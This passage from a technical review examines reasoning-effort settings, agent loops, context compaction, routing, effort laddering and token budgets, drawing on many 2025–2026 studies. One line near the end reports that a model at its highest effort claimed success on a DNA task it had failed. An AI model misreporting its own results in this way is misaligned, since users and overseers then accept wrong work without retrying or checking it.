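| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7%, $4.78 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

All five models improved, four of them by 20 points or more. Each model had about 450 runs at each effort level, ten times as many as in the SWE-Bench Pro test. DeepSWE's makers say its tasks are original, so there should also have been fewer existing fixes for the models to look up.

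Raising the effort from low to xhigh increased Sol's cost per solved task from $2.83 to $7.56. For Luna, it reduced the cost from $1.04 to $0.60, because Luna solved almost nothing at low effort. Luna at xhigh also solved more tasks than Sol at low effort, for a quarter of the money. A user who compares effort levels on a single model would miss that option.

These gains are compatible with the weaker results elsewhere, because the tests covered different parts of the accuracy–token curve. The table compares the bottom of each model's range with the top, but the curve can be flat near the top. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, solved 90 of the DeepSWE tasks at least once at high effort and 85 at xhigh. Kimi K3 gained nothing from high to max in the test by Zeng, Lu and colleagues, which fits this pattern. So do DeepSeek's own figures for V4-Pro, which rose only slightly between those levels on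 tasks the model had nearly mastered. A developer's chart can therefore rise from low to max even if a user who moves up one level sees no difference.

Small tests also miss real gains. Reliably detecting a rise in success rate from about 75% to 80% takes roughly 1,200 runs at each effort level, or 13 to 14 runs of each Terminal-Bench task, by the rule of thumb used earlier for s1. Comparing the same tasks at both levels reduces that number somewhat, but one run per task is still far too few.

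### When more effort changes nothing

A larger test, *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), also found no gain from higher effort. In each of 150 tasks, agents sorted 36 to 60 short records into folders and subfolders, and were scored out of 100 on how well the folders matched the records' original organization. GPT-5.6 Terra, in OpenAI's Codex harness, averaged between 64.0 and 64.4 in three runs through all the tasks at medium effort, and 63.3 in one run at high effort. The estimated effect of using high rather than medium effort was −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7.

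That rules out all but a very small improvement for this model from medium to high effort. But high effort used only 12% more tokens than medium, and Ou and colleagues tested no other model at two effort levels. The type of mistake may also matter. When asked to sort sentences from meeting summaries by meeting, agents mostly sorted them by topic, and 54% of the folders they made mixed several meetings. An agent that has decided to sort by topic can reason for longer about where each sentence goes and still end up with the wrong folders.

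Token use doesn't reliably predict scores across models either. On the meeting summaries, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol used about four times as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and scored 27 points higher, but Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash used even more tokens than GPT-6.1 Sol and scored about half as much. On discussions of software problems, GPT-6.1 Sol used about five times as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and scored only 3 points higher. Ou and colleagues warn that harnesses count tokens differently, so the token ratios are approximate.

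## Repetition and loops in long agent runs

In a long run, an agent can spend tokens repeating earlier steps. It may reread a file or repeat a search that found nothing, as in the high-token coding runs that Bai and colleagues studied. Skipping repeats that bring nothing new could save tokens, but it is less clear whether this would also make failing runs succeed.

### What counts as a loop

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give a definition that software can apply. Write aₜ for the tool call at step t and oₜ for its result. Step t is a repeat if, for some earlier step i,

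(aₜ, oₜ) = (aᵢ, oᵢ),

ignoring differences in spacing and in the order of a call's arguments. A looping run contains at least one repeat, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop. In one of their examples, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. The first search was useful and the other two were repeats.

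Because the definition includes the result, rerunning a test after an edit doesn't count as a repeat if the result has changed. But if the test fails with exactly the same message, the rerun counts as a repeat, even though the agent has learned that its edit didn't work. The definition also misses repeats of a useless search when the agent rewords it.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, count an action as repeated only if the agent takes it again in the same observed state, rather than comparing results. In their text games, that state includes things like the agent's location, possessions and available actions. Rerunning a test after an edit counts as a new step under this rule, because the files have changed.

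### Why models repeat themselves

Models also loop within a single chain of reasoning, without using tools. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) had open reasoning models answer AIME problems 20 times each at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token; at zero, it always picks the most probable one. Every model looped at low temperatures. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 looped in 76% of its responses and the 32-billion version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the model it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%.

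Pipis and colleagues attribute the student model's extra looping to imperfect learning, since a student that had learned perfectly would loop no more than its teacher. Suppose that at one point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The student has learned that a new step is likely but can't distinguish the correct one among five candidates, so it gives each of them 14%. The restatement, at 30%, becomes the most probable choice. At temperature zero the student restates the fact, returns to the same choice and restates the fact again. In general, if the easy action has probability p and the student can't distinguish n hard ones, each hard one gets (1 − p)/n. Harder problems should then produce more loops, and OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones.

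Each repetition of a passage also raises the probability that the model will repeat it again. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the student models' responses were still much longer than their teacher's. More random sampling can end a loop without producing the step the model was missing.

Failed calls that stay in an agent's context are another source of repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. After the harness added a wrong call and its error message to the context, that call's share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the rise remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, and Gumaan attributes 83% of the rise to the text of the call itself. Clearer error messages made no measurable difference, and messages that quoted the failed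 call made a repeat slightly more likely. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, so it may be small in the much larger models that people use as agents.

Mistakes in the context also make new mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words came in. They then replaced the models' past answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less often a model got the hundredth addition right, even though the scoring didn't penalise a wrong total carried over from the previous turn. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected. Turning reasoning off to save tokens may therefore make an agent less accurate late in a run, once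 it has made a few mistakes.

Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes an early case of repetition in very long runs. Once its context had grown well past 100,000 tokens, an agent playing Pokémon tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans.

### How compaction adds repeats

Compaction can delete the record of what the agent has already done. Chen and colleagues tested this on CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. With its full history, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs. When the harness summarized the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, the loop rate rose to 57.3%. With a threshold of 2,048 tokens, the rate was 64.7%.

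To find out why agents repeat calls, researchers prepared two versions of each of 300 histories, one with the agent's latest call and its result and one without. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time when it could see the record and 48.8% of the time when it couldn't. Missing records therefore cause many of the repeats, but not all. Under compaction, a quarter of the runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context. The loop rate was between 52.0% and 62.7% even when summaries explicitly listed past actions.

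These rates are probably higher than most users would see. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B at temperature zero, where loops are most common, and their compaction thresholds were far below the 130,000 tokens that McFadyen and colleagues used.

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, tested compaction with seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks. Their harness rewrote a short working memory after every step and gave the model that memory in place of the full history. Prompts stayed at about three times the length of the first prompt, whereas full histories grew to 14 times that length. But the rewriting took an extra call at every step. Total input rose by 4% to 17%, while output grew 2.3 to 3.5 times as large and the cost per task 1.2 to 1.8 times as large.

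The models repeated themselves for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash mostly fetched information again because a rewrite had dropped it. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 mostly rechecked information, and 81% of their repeated actions concerned a value that was still in memory. On one question about stock exchanges, GPT-5.5 needed five to seven calls without compaction. With compaction, it recorded the same answer by its ninth call, then took about 300 more actions to verify it.

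Under compaction, GPT-5.5 made at least 100 model calls on 22% of tasks that need one to three steps and on 70% of tasks that need eleven or more. Sourati and colleagues call these runs "long loops", but the measure counts calls rather than repeats, so it also includes long, productive runs. If the count includes memory rewrites, 100 calls amount to only about 50 actions. But a three-step task shouldn't take even 50 actions, so the 22% is hard to explain without loops.

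Compaction changed accuracy little for most models and tasks, but it did worse on very long runs, where it should have been most useful. In runs whose full prompt exceeded 60,000 tokens per call, it halved the tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points (95% interval 1.6 to 5.0). An agent has little choice but to compact once its history no longer fits in its context window, and GLM-4.7-Flash gained 7.1 points on the tasks in one benchmark where that had happened. When the history still fits, this kind of compaction trades some accuracy for fewer tokens.

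### Do loops cause failure?

Chen and colleagues compared looping and loop-free runs of six models on CodeGym, all with compaction.

| Model | Looping runs that failed | Loop-free runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 12% |

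The gap is large for every model, but task difficulty can produce it, just as it makes long answers look bad. Hard tasks take more steps, which gives an agent more chances to repeat a step. If every step had a 5% chance of being a repeat, about 40% of 10-step runs and 64% of 20-step runs would contain at least one repeat. Qwen3-8B's looping runs were on average 10.5 actions longer than its loop-free runs and contained 6.5 repeats, so they would have been about four actions longer even without the repeats.

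Sourati and colleagues also found that whether a run loops depends on the task. They could predict fairly well which runs would loop under compaction from the length of the same model's run on the same task without compaction, but the model's general habits didn't help at all.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that faults mostly occurred early. In a third of the runs, an agent detected the fault, but it was never repaired as a result. The sample contains only failures, so we can't tell from it how often agents recover, but the findings are consistent with the idea that a loop is often a late symptom of an earlier mistake.

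Experiments that remove the repeats provide better evidence. Gumaan ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps each, and varied how the harness handled failed calls.

| What the harness does after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
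| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps the call but blocks the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Blocking repeats removed most of them, but the model solved no more tasks. It often wrote ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call, and avoiding loops doesn't fix that. Deleting the failed attempt worked worst, because at temperature zero a model that sees the same context again makes the same call. With 24 tasks, the difference between 42% and 33% is only two tasks, so the table is much stronger evidence about repetition than about success.

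Yu and colleagues found that blocking repeats can help a more capable agent. They used Jev, a fast, cheap model that picks an action from a list without writing any reasoning. Alone, Jev solved 39 of 100 tasks in MapReader, a text game about finding and fetching things. It solved all 36 tasks on which it never repeated an action more than twice in the same state, but only 3 of the other 64. When the software replaced such repeats with Jev's next-best action, Jev solved 62 tasks. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model that can reason, took over for two actions each time Jev looped, the pair solved 97.

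For Jev, the loops themselves accounted for about 23 of the 61 failures, since breaking them was enough to recover that many tasks. In most of the others, Jev needed a better idea of what to do next. Success doesn't simply follow from having fewer repeats, since the version that only blocked repeats had 42 excess repeats and the version with help had 282.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether help from a second language model, GLM-5.3, works better when a loop triggers it. GLM-5.3 took over either at loops or at random steps, with about the same number of actions per task in both cases.

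| Game | When GLM-5.3 took over | Tasks solved | GLM-5.3's actions per task | All actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapReader | At loops | 99% | 4.5 | 22.0 |
| MapReader | At random | 74% | 4.6 | 44.0 |
| Cooking | At loops | 86% | 4.2 | 23.4 |
| Cooking | At random | 75% | 4.2 | 35.6 |

So a loop is a good sign that an agent needs help, even if something else went wrong first. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because GLM-5.3 took up to two actions in a row at loops but only one at random steps. That difference probably matters little. In a separate test on 60 tasks with DeepSeek as the helper, the agent solved 52 tasks when DeepSeek took over for one action at each loop and 53 when it took over for two.

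### Five ways to deal with one loop

In one of Yu and colleagues' runs in ALFWorld, a text game about housework, Jev has to put a cool tomato in the microwave but puts it in without cooling it. Jev then examines the closed microwave, opens it, sees the tomato, closes it and examines it again. Without intervention, Jev repeats this loop until it reaches the limit of 100 steps. To compare how many tokens the possible remedies would use, suppose that the prompt starts at 2,000 tokens and every step adds 100. The formula for an agent's total input then gives 695,000 tokens for the 100 steps.

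**Detecting the repeat.** At step 27, Jev proposes to examine the closed microwave for the third time. Software that counts state-action pairs detects the repeat and blocks the action. The counting uses no tokens, but it has to cover the whole run because Jev is cycling through three different actions. A rule in the coding harness OpenHands that checks for the same action and result four times in a row would miss this loop on its own. In a small test on 60 tasks, intervening at the third proposal solved 53, as many as intervening at the second, and used 17% fewer calls to the language model. Waiting for the fourth solved only 47 and used more calls than intervening at the third.

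**Changing what the agent sees.** The harness could add a note that the microwave holds a tomato that is still warm. A 20-token note would add fewer than 1,500 tokens in total, even if Jev rereads it at every step up to the limit. However, the model may ignore it. Chen and colleagues tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned their earlier results. Qwen3-8B still proposed repeats on 71% of tasks, about as often as before, and used no fewer tokens. Gumaan's results suggest describing a failure without quoting the failed call, though in the tomato run every call succeeded but did nothing useful.

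**Handing over to another model.** In the actual run, a language model opened the microwave, took out the tomato and handed control back to Jev, which finished the task at step 34. With the assumed prompt sizes, the two models together read about 129,000 tokens, less than a fifth of what Jev reads when it loops until the limit. The language model costs more per token but takes only two of the 34 actions.

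Helping Jev out of loops can save more money than the helper costs. Jev alone solved 77.6% of ALFWorld tasks at an average cost of 0.74 cents per task. With Qwen3.8-Flash as the helper, it solved 97.8% at 0.55 cents. Using a stronger model only as a helper also costs less than using it throughout. GPT-6-Astra solved every ALFWorld task either way, but the cost per task was 46 cents when it took every action and 5 cents when it only helped Jev out of loops.

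In the cooking game, however, GPT-6-Astra solved all 100 tasks when it acted throughout but only 83 as a helper. All 17 failures followed an action by Jev that couldn't be undone. An agent can make a fatal mistake like this without repeating itself, so a loop detector doesn't warn of it.

**Training against repeats.** Chen and colleagues use the loops as training material. For each repeated action, their software finds the first later action in the same run that is different and isn't a repeat. Training then makes the later action more probable, and the repeated one less probable, at the point where the agent looped. The method needs no answer key or judge. In the tomato run, training would make the second look at the microwave less probable and taking the tomato out more probable. The software would skip the reopening, which counts as a repeat because it shows the same tomato as before.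 That lesson would be flawed, because the agent has to open the microwave before it can take the tomato out.

The method still works, apparently because the model mainly learns what to avoid. The table shows results on CodeGym with compaction. The token counts include each piece of text only once, even if the model rereads it.

| Model | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
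|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 | 12,700 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 42.9% | 45.1% | 15.3 | 13,300 |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 12.3% | 52.3% | 8.2 | 8,600 |
| Qwen3-32B, before | 38.5% | 37.7% | 13.5 | 11,400 |
| Qwen3-32B, after | 12.9% | 44.8% | 8.8 | 8,100 |

The two larger models solved about seven points more, while Qwen3-8B solved as many tasks as before with about half the tokens. Fewer repeats can't account for the whole saving, because Qwen3-8B had averaged only about four repeats per task (6.5 in each looping run, with loops in 57.3% of runs) and now takes ten fewer steps. Much of the saving comes from ending runs sooner. When Chen and colleagues put the model back at points where it had looped, it repeated the action 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%, but it chose the recorded way out of the loop no more often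 than before. Instead, it declared the task finished 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. On tasks the model was going to fail anyway, stopping early saves tokens without reducing the number of tasks solved.

A version trained on several kinds of task looped less in two other environments, AppWorld and ScienceWorld, but the share of tasks solved there, already very low, fell slightly. Training uses tokens once, for the practice runs and the updates, and adds no overhead to later runs.

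If the harness ends the tomato run at the third proposal, Jev has read about 89,000 tokens, 13% of what it would have read by the limit. The task fails, as it would have if Jev had continued alone, but the helper would have completed it using another 40,000 tokens.

### Why stopping at a loop differs from a cap

Agent software usually limits how many steps an agent can take. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) cites the caps on iterations in LangChain and on turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and warns that an agent without an effective limit can loop forever. A cap is a sensible last resort, but it stops agents that are making slow progress as well as those that are stuck.

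In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 runs, each limited to 100 steps. It succeeds at step 20 in 60 of the runs and at step 60 in another 15. In the other 25, it starts to loop after step 30 and never recovers.

| Rule | Total steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 100 steps only | 4,600 | 75 |
| Cap at 33 steps | 2,520 | 60 |
| Stop after three repeats | 2,925 | 75 |

The cap cuts steps by 45% but loses 15 tasks. Stopping at loops cuts steps by 36% and loses none, because it ends only runs that more steps would not have helped. AISI's gains from large token budgets come from the runs that succeed slowly.

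AISI used a stopping rule of this kind in McFadyen and colleagues' tests. A separate model compared each agent's submissions and ended the run when three or more in a row were equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of the runs on four of the five main benchmarks, and the token cap ended the rest. On the fifth, TerminalBench, 34.5% of runs used up their token budget. The rule also ended runs in which an agent had solved the problem and kept resubmitting its solution, so these figures don't mean that nearly every agent was stuck.

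A fixed limit is hard to set because the number of useful submissions varied a great deal. Agents got 90% of the benefit of resubmitting within three submissions on FrontierMath, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. A limit of three would have done almost no harm on FrontierMath but much more on Humanity's Last Exam. The guard instead let agents continue for as long as their answers kept changing. It also uses tokens, because the judge reads every submission, and the reported budgets don't include them. McFadyen and colleagues don't report a comparison with unguarded runs, so the number of late successes the guard prevented is unknown.

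That number could be large if a guard reacts too quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 52% of the CodeGym tasks on which it looped, so a harness that ended its runs at the first repeat would have lost those successes. A first or second repeat justifies an interruption that uses few tokens, such as a note or a brief handover. Ending the run makes more sense if the repeats continue after that, or if the agent already has an answer and is only checking it again, as GPT-5.5 did for 300 actions.

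## Deciding how many tokens to spend on a task

A loop detector acts only after an agent has started wasting tokens. If users knew in advance how much reasoning a task needed, they could reserve long reasoning for hard tasks.

### The ideal router

A router is software that chooses a model or an effort level for each task. Sun and colleagues used their recorded runs to calculate what an ideal router would achieve. For each task, this router picks the cheapest effort level at which the agent succeeded, or the cheapest overall if the agent failed at every level. Nobody can build such a router, because it would have to know how every run ended before choosing one, so its results are only a bound on what a real router could achieve.

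The ideal router's score is too generous even as an upper bound. With one run per effort level, the router gets several chances at each task and keeps any success, as pass@k does. If effort made no difference and an agent solved every task half the time, an ideal router with five levels would still solve 97% of the tasks (1 − 0.5⁵) by picking the lucky runs. Part of the gap between real routers and the ideal one is therefore due to luck, which no router could predict.

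### Predicting what a task needs

Bai and colleagues had eight models predict their own token use on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each model could inspect the project and run commands before estimating, but was told not to attempt the repair. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those predictions explained about 15% of the variation. All eight models tended to underestimate their use, especially of input tokens.

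The predictions could also be expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions cost about a third as much as doing the task, and GPT-5.2's cost less than 6% as much. Predictions by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task.

No method could predict token use perfectly, because the same agent's use varies so much between runs of the same task. Human judgments of difficulty are also a weak guide to token use. Of the tasks that experts expected a programmer to finish within 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

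A user choosing an effort level needs to know only the lowest level that will work, not an exact token count. Sun and colleagues showed each model the task description and asked it to name that level. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. In one comparison, on the original SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% of the tasks with either method, and its own choices cost 3.1% less than random ones. Making each choice cost only about 0.4 cents, so the problem is that the predictions were poor, not that they were expensive. These models had not seen the code, unlike Bai and colleagues' agents, and a description may not show what makes a task difficult.

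### How laddering works

Laddering replaces the prediction with a trial. The user runs the task at low effort, checks the result, and tries again at high effort only if the check fails. Let c₁ be the average cost of a low-effort attempt, c₂ the average cost of a high-effort attempt, and p₁ the chance that low effort succeeds. The user always pays c₁ and also pays c₂ when the first attempt fails, so

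expected cost = c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂.

Going straight to high effort costs c₂. Laddering is cheaper when c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ < c₂, which simplifies to

c₁ < p₁c₂.

For example, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $0.27 at low effort (c₁) and $1.24 at xhigh (c₂) on the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it solved at every effort level. At these costs, laddering breaks even when low effort succeeds 22% of the time.

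| Chance that low effort succeeds | Cost of laddering | Compared with always using high effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.39 | 12% more |
| 22% | $1.24 | the same |
| 50% | $0.89 | 28% less |
| 80% | $0.52 | 58% less |

Real costs would differ, because a failed attempt often uses more tokens than a successful one. A long failed attempt at low effort raises c₁, and the whole increase counts against laddering. A long retry at high effort doesn't count against it, because a user who always chose high effort would have made that attempt too. Strictly, then, c₂ in the condition is the cost of high effort on the tasks that low effort would have solved.

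### What laddering saved

Sun and colleagues reconstructed laddering from each model's recorded runs at its lowest and highest reasoning levels, rather than running it as a separate experiment. The reconstruction counts a task as solved if either run solved it, so laddering's success rate could not fall below that of the highest level. They report that it matched or beat the highest level for every model and benchmark. The method guaranteed that result, but it did not determine whether laddering would cost more or less than using the highest level alone.

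For the median model, laddering cost 25.3% less than always using the highest level on AIME, 41.5% less on GPQA Diamond and 15.5% less on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. It was cheaper for every model on AIME and GPQA Diamond, and for seven of the eight on SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it cost more for half of the models. The last column below adds the value of the user's waiting time.

| Model | Change in the bill | Change including waiting time |
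|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

The median change in the bill is a 1.7% increase. Laddering saves money only if the first attempt is much cheaper than the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost 88% more with laddering, so its low-effort attempts must have cost nearly as much as its max-effort ones, or more. GLM-5.2 has no low setting, so its first attempt was already at high effort. The comparison also makes laddering look better than it should for Sol and Kimi K3, because both solved more Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort than at their highest level.

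To include waiting, Sun and colleagues use

total cost = bill + w × N / (3600 × r),

where w is the value of an hour of the user's time, N is the number of tokens the model writes, and r is its speed in tokens per second. They set w at $33.54, the average American hourly wage. At 50 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens take 200 seconds, which adds $1.86. The formula assumes that the user does nothing else in the meantime, and it leaves out the time that tools take to run. For an agent that works overnight, the bill alone is the better measure.

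### Two tries at high effort

Laddering has an advantage over a single high-effort run because it includes an outside check of the first attempt and a second attempt if that check fails. A fairer comparison is with a high-effort run that is repeated at high effort if it fails the same check. Sun and colleagues made this comparison with the DeepSWE runs, and the table shows what users would lose and save by laddering instead.

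| Model | Laddering: solved, cost per task | Success lost | Money saved per task | Money saved per lost success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.1%, $0.31 | 13.5 points | $0.12 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.6%, $1.69 | 7.4 points | $0.69 | $9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.8%, $3.80 | 3.1 points | $2.25 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 5.2 points | $6.61 | $127 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 4.0 points | $0.64 | $16 |

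With every model, two tries at high effort solved more tasks than laddering but cost more. Which is better depends on what a solved task is worth. With Luna, each additional solved task costs only 87 cents, so few users would want to save money by laddering. With Claude Sonnet 5, it costs $127, so laddering is better for anyone who values another solved task at less than that.

These figures also assume the check is always right. Suppose low effort fails on 40% of tasks and the user's tests miss a quarter of those failures. With laddering, the user then accepts a wrong result on 10% of tasks and never retries them at high effort. A programmer with thorough tests can rely on laddering far more than someone who asks for a market analysis. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for tests, since Sol at its highest effort reported success on the DNA task it had failed.

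### Stopping on confidence

When software has no outside way to check an answer, it can look for signs of confidence in the model's token probabilities. *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRefine, a method that measures how strongly the model favors a few of the 20 most likely tokens at each point and averages this over 16 stretches of the finished attempt. A small neural network then accepts the answer, tells the model to re-examine its reasoning, or tells it to try another approach.

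On the 2025 Harvard–MIT competition (HMMT), CoRefine raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 58.0% with a single attempt to 81.3%. It averaged about 2.7 rounds per problem across all the tests. Jin and colleagues describe this as a 190-fold reduction in tokens compared with a vote among 512 attempts. By their own token totals, however, CoRefine used four to eight times as many tokens as a single attempt by the DeepSeek model.

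In a version with several branches, the answer was right on 87 of the 94 problems where at least half of the network's decisions were to stop. On HMMT, where the model was least accurate, the answer was right on 16 of 20 such problems. Jin and colleagues seem to have trained the network on attempts at some of the test problems, so these figures may be too high.

Confidence also becomes a useful signal only late in an attempt. In the first 30%, the model was slightly more confident on average in wrong attempts than in right ones. It was clearly more confident in right attempts only in the last 30%, when it had already written most of its tokens. Checking confidence can therefore avoid an unnecessary second attempt, but it can't save many tokens on the first.

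### Training a model to choose

A developer can also train the choice into the model. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, gave a small model a bonus for correct answers that use few tokens. A correct answer without reasoning earns the full bonus. With reasoning, the bonus is multiplied by

exp(−αT/τ),

where T is the length of the response, τ is the original model's average length on that problem, and α is 0.9 times the original model's success rate. On a problem that the original model always solved, a response of average length keeps 41% of the bonus and one twice as long keeps 17%. On a problem that it solved a tenth of the time, those figures are 91% and 84%. Long reasoning therefore costs the model little on hard problems.

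On a mixed set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model used reasoning in about 20% of its attempts at the easiest problems and over 70% of its attempts at the hardest. On AIME 2024, its pass@3 rose from 46% to 56% with 27.9% fewer tokens. It used reasoning on every AIME problem, so the saving came from shorter reasoning rather than from skipping it. The 7-billion-parameter version used more tokens on AIME than the original model of that size.

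Other results in the paper suggest that ordinary further training explains the AIME gain. DeepScaleR-Preview, trained on the same problems without the bonus, scored 58% using 8,473 tokens, while the When2Think model used 10,236. The bonus was more useful on GSM-Plus, a set of reworded primary-school problems, where both models scored about 85% and When2Think used 23% fewer tokens.

### Telling an agent its budget

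An agent might plan better if it were told how many tokens it had left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) proposes showing an agent at every step how many tool calls it has used and how many remain, so that it can adapt without further training. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea for tokens against a placebo, a sentence of similar length saying that the task belonged to a batch of evaluations. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, made 544 attempts to repair short Python programs in each condition. The token cap was 1,532.

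| Condition | Runs that succeeded | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No cap, but a stated budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap and placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap and stated budget | 57.9% | 609 |

Knowing the budget apparently didn't help the agent. Stating the budget added 4.4 points, but the placebo, an irrelevant sentence, added 7.2 (a difference of −2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to +0.7). A running countdown didn't help either. The cap allowed only about two attempts at each program, which left little to plan, so the result may not hold for an agent with a budget of millions of tokens.

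The cap itself reduced tokens per solved task about twelvefold but lowered the success rate by 20 points. Without it, a quarter of the runs reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and those runs must have used most of the tokens. Much of the saving therefore came from stopping failing runs, but the cap also stopped runs that would have succeeded on a later try.

An agent that recognized its own hopeless runs could avoid that loss. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs by five models and, at each step, asked the same model to estimate a range for the tokens it still needed or to declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the tokens they needed more often than they overestimated them. On failed runs, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

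Stopping when the model labeled the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. If three runs in ten fail and all runs are equally long, that saves 8% to 19% of all tokens. A live agent would also have to spend tokens on the estimates.

Training seems to keep agents within a budget better than an instruction in the prompt does. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents trained with feedback on their total and remaining budgets learned to stay within limits on steps, tokens and tool calls, including limits that weren't used in training. When step limits were tighter, the agents made more tool calls per step. L1 showed similar control over the length of single answers.

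### Effort levels are not fixed amounts

All these methods depend on "low" and "high" having a stable meaning. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) compared two requests to Claude Sonnet 5 that should have been equivalent. One asked for high effort, and the other left the setting out, which according to Anthropic's documentation also means high. In 150 calls each on AIME 2026 problems, the explicit request cost an average of 8.0 cents per call and the other 7.0 cents. The difference in accuracy, 92.7% against 91.3%, could easily be chance. The median costs were almost equal, so a few expensive calls produced most of the gap in average cost. Moon always queued the explicit request first, so the order may also have affected the result.

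The default effort level also varies by model. It is medium on the GPT-5.6 models and high on Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. But the documentation for Opus 4.8 says that thinking is off unless the user requests it, while users can't turn thinking off on Fable 5.

Some users buy access through relays, companies that pass requests on to the developer and can change the effort setting on the way. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a test that doesn't rely on the relay's token counts. Each problem is sent twice in random order, once at the effort the user pays for and once at a lower level. If the relay treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the probability that the paid level wins seven times in a row is only 0.8%. Such a streak is therefore good evidence that the relay delivers the extra effort.

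Six of seven commercial relays failed at least one audit. Relays failed 20 of the 89 audits in total. Nine failures were classed as downgrades and 11 as upgrades, in which the relay apparently ran low-effort requests at a higher level. Upgrades can also cost users money. One relay charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as another that handled it correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also report that effort levels drift over time on an unaltered connection. The gap in Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy between the two effort levels ranged from 7 to 26 points across four dates. But each date had only 28 to 50 pairs of requests, so chance could explain that range.

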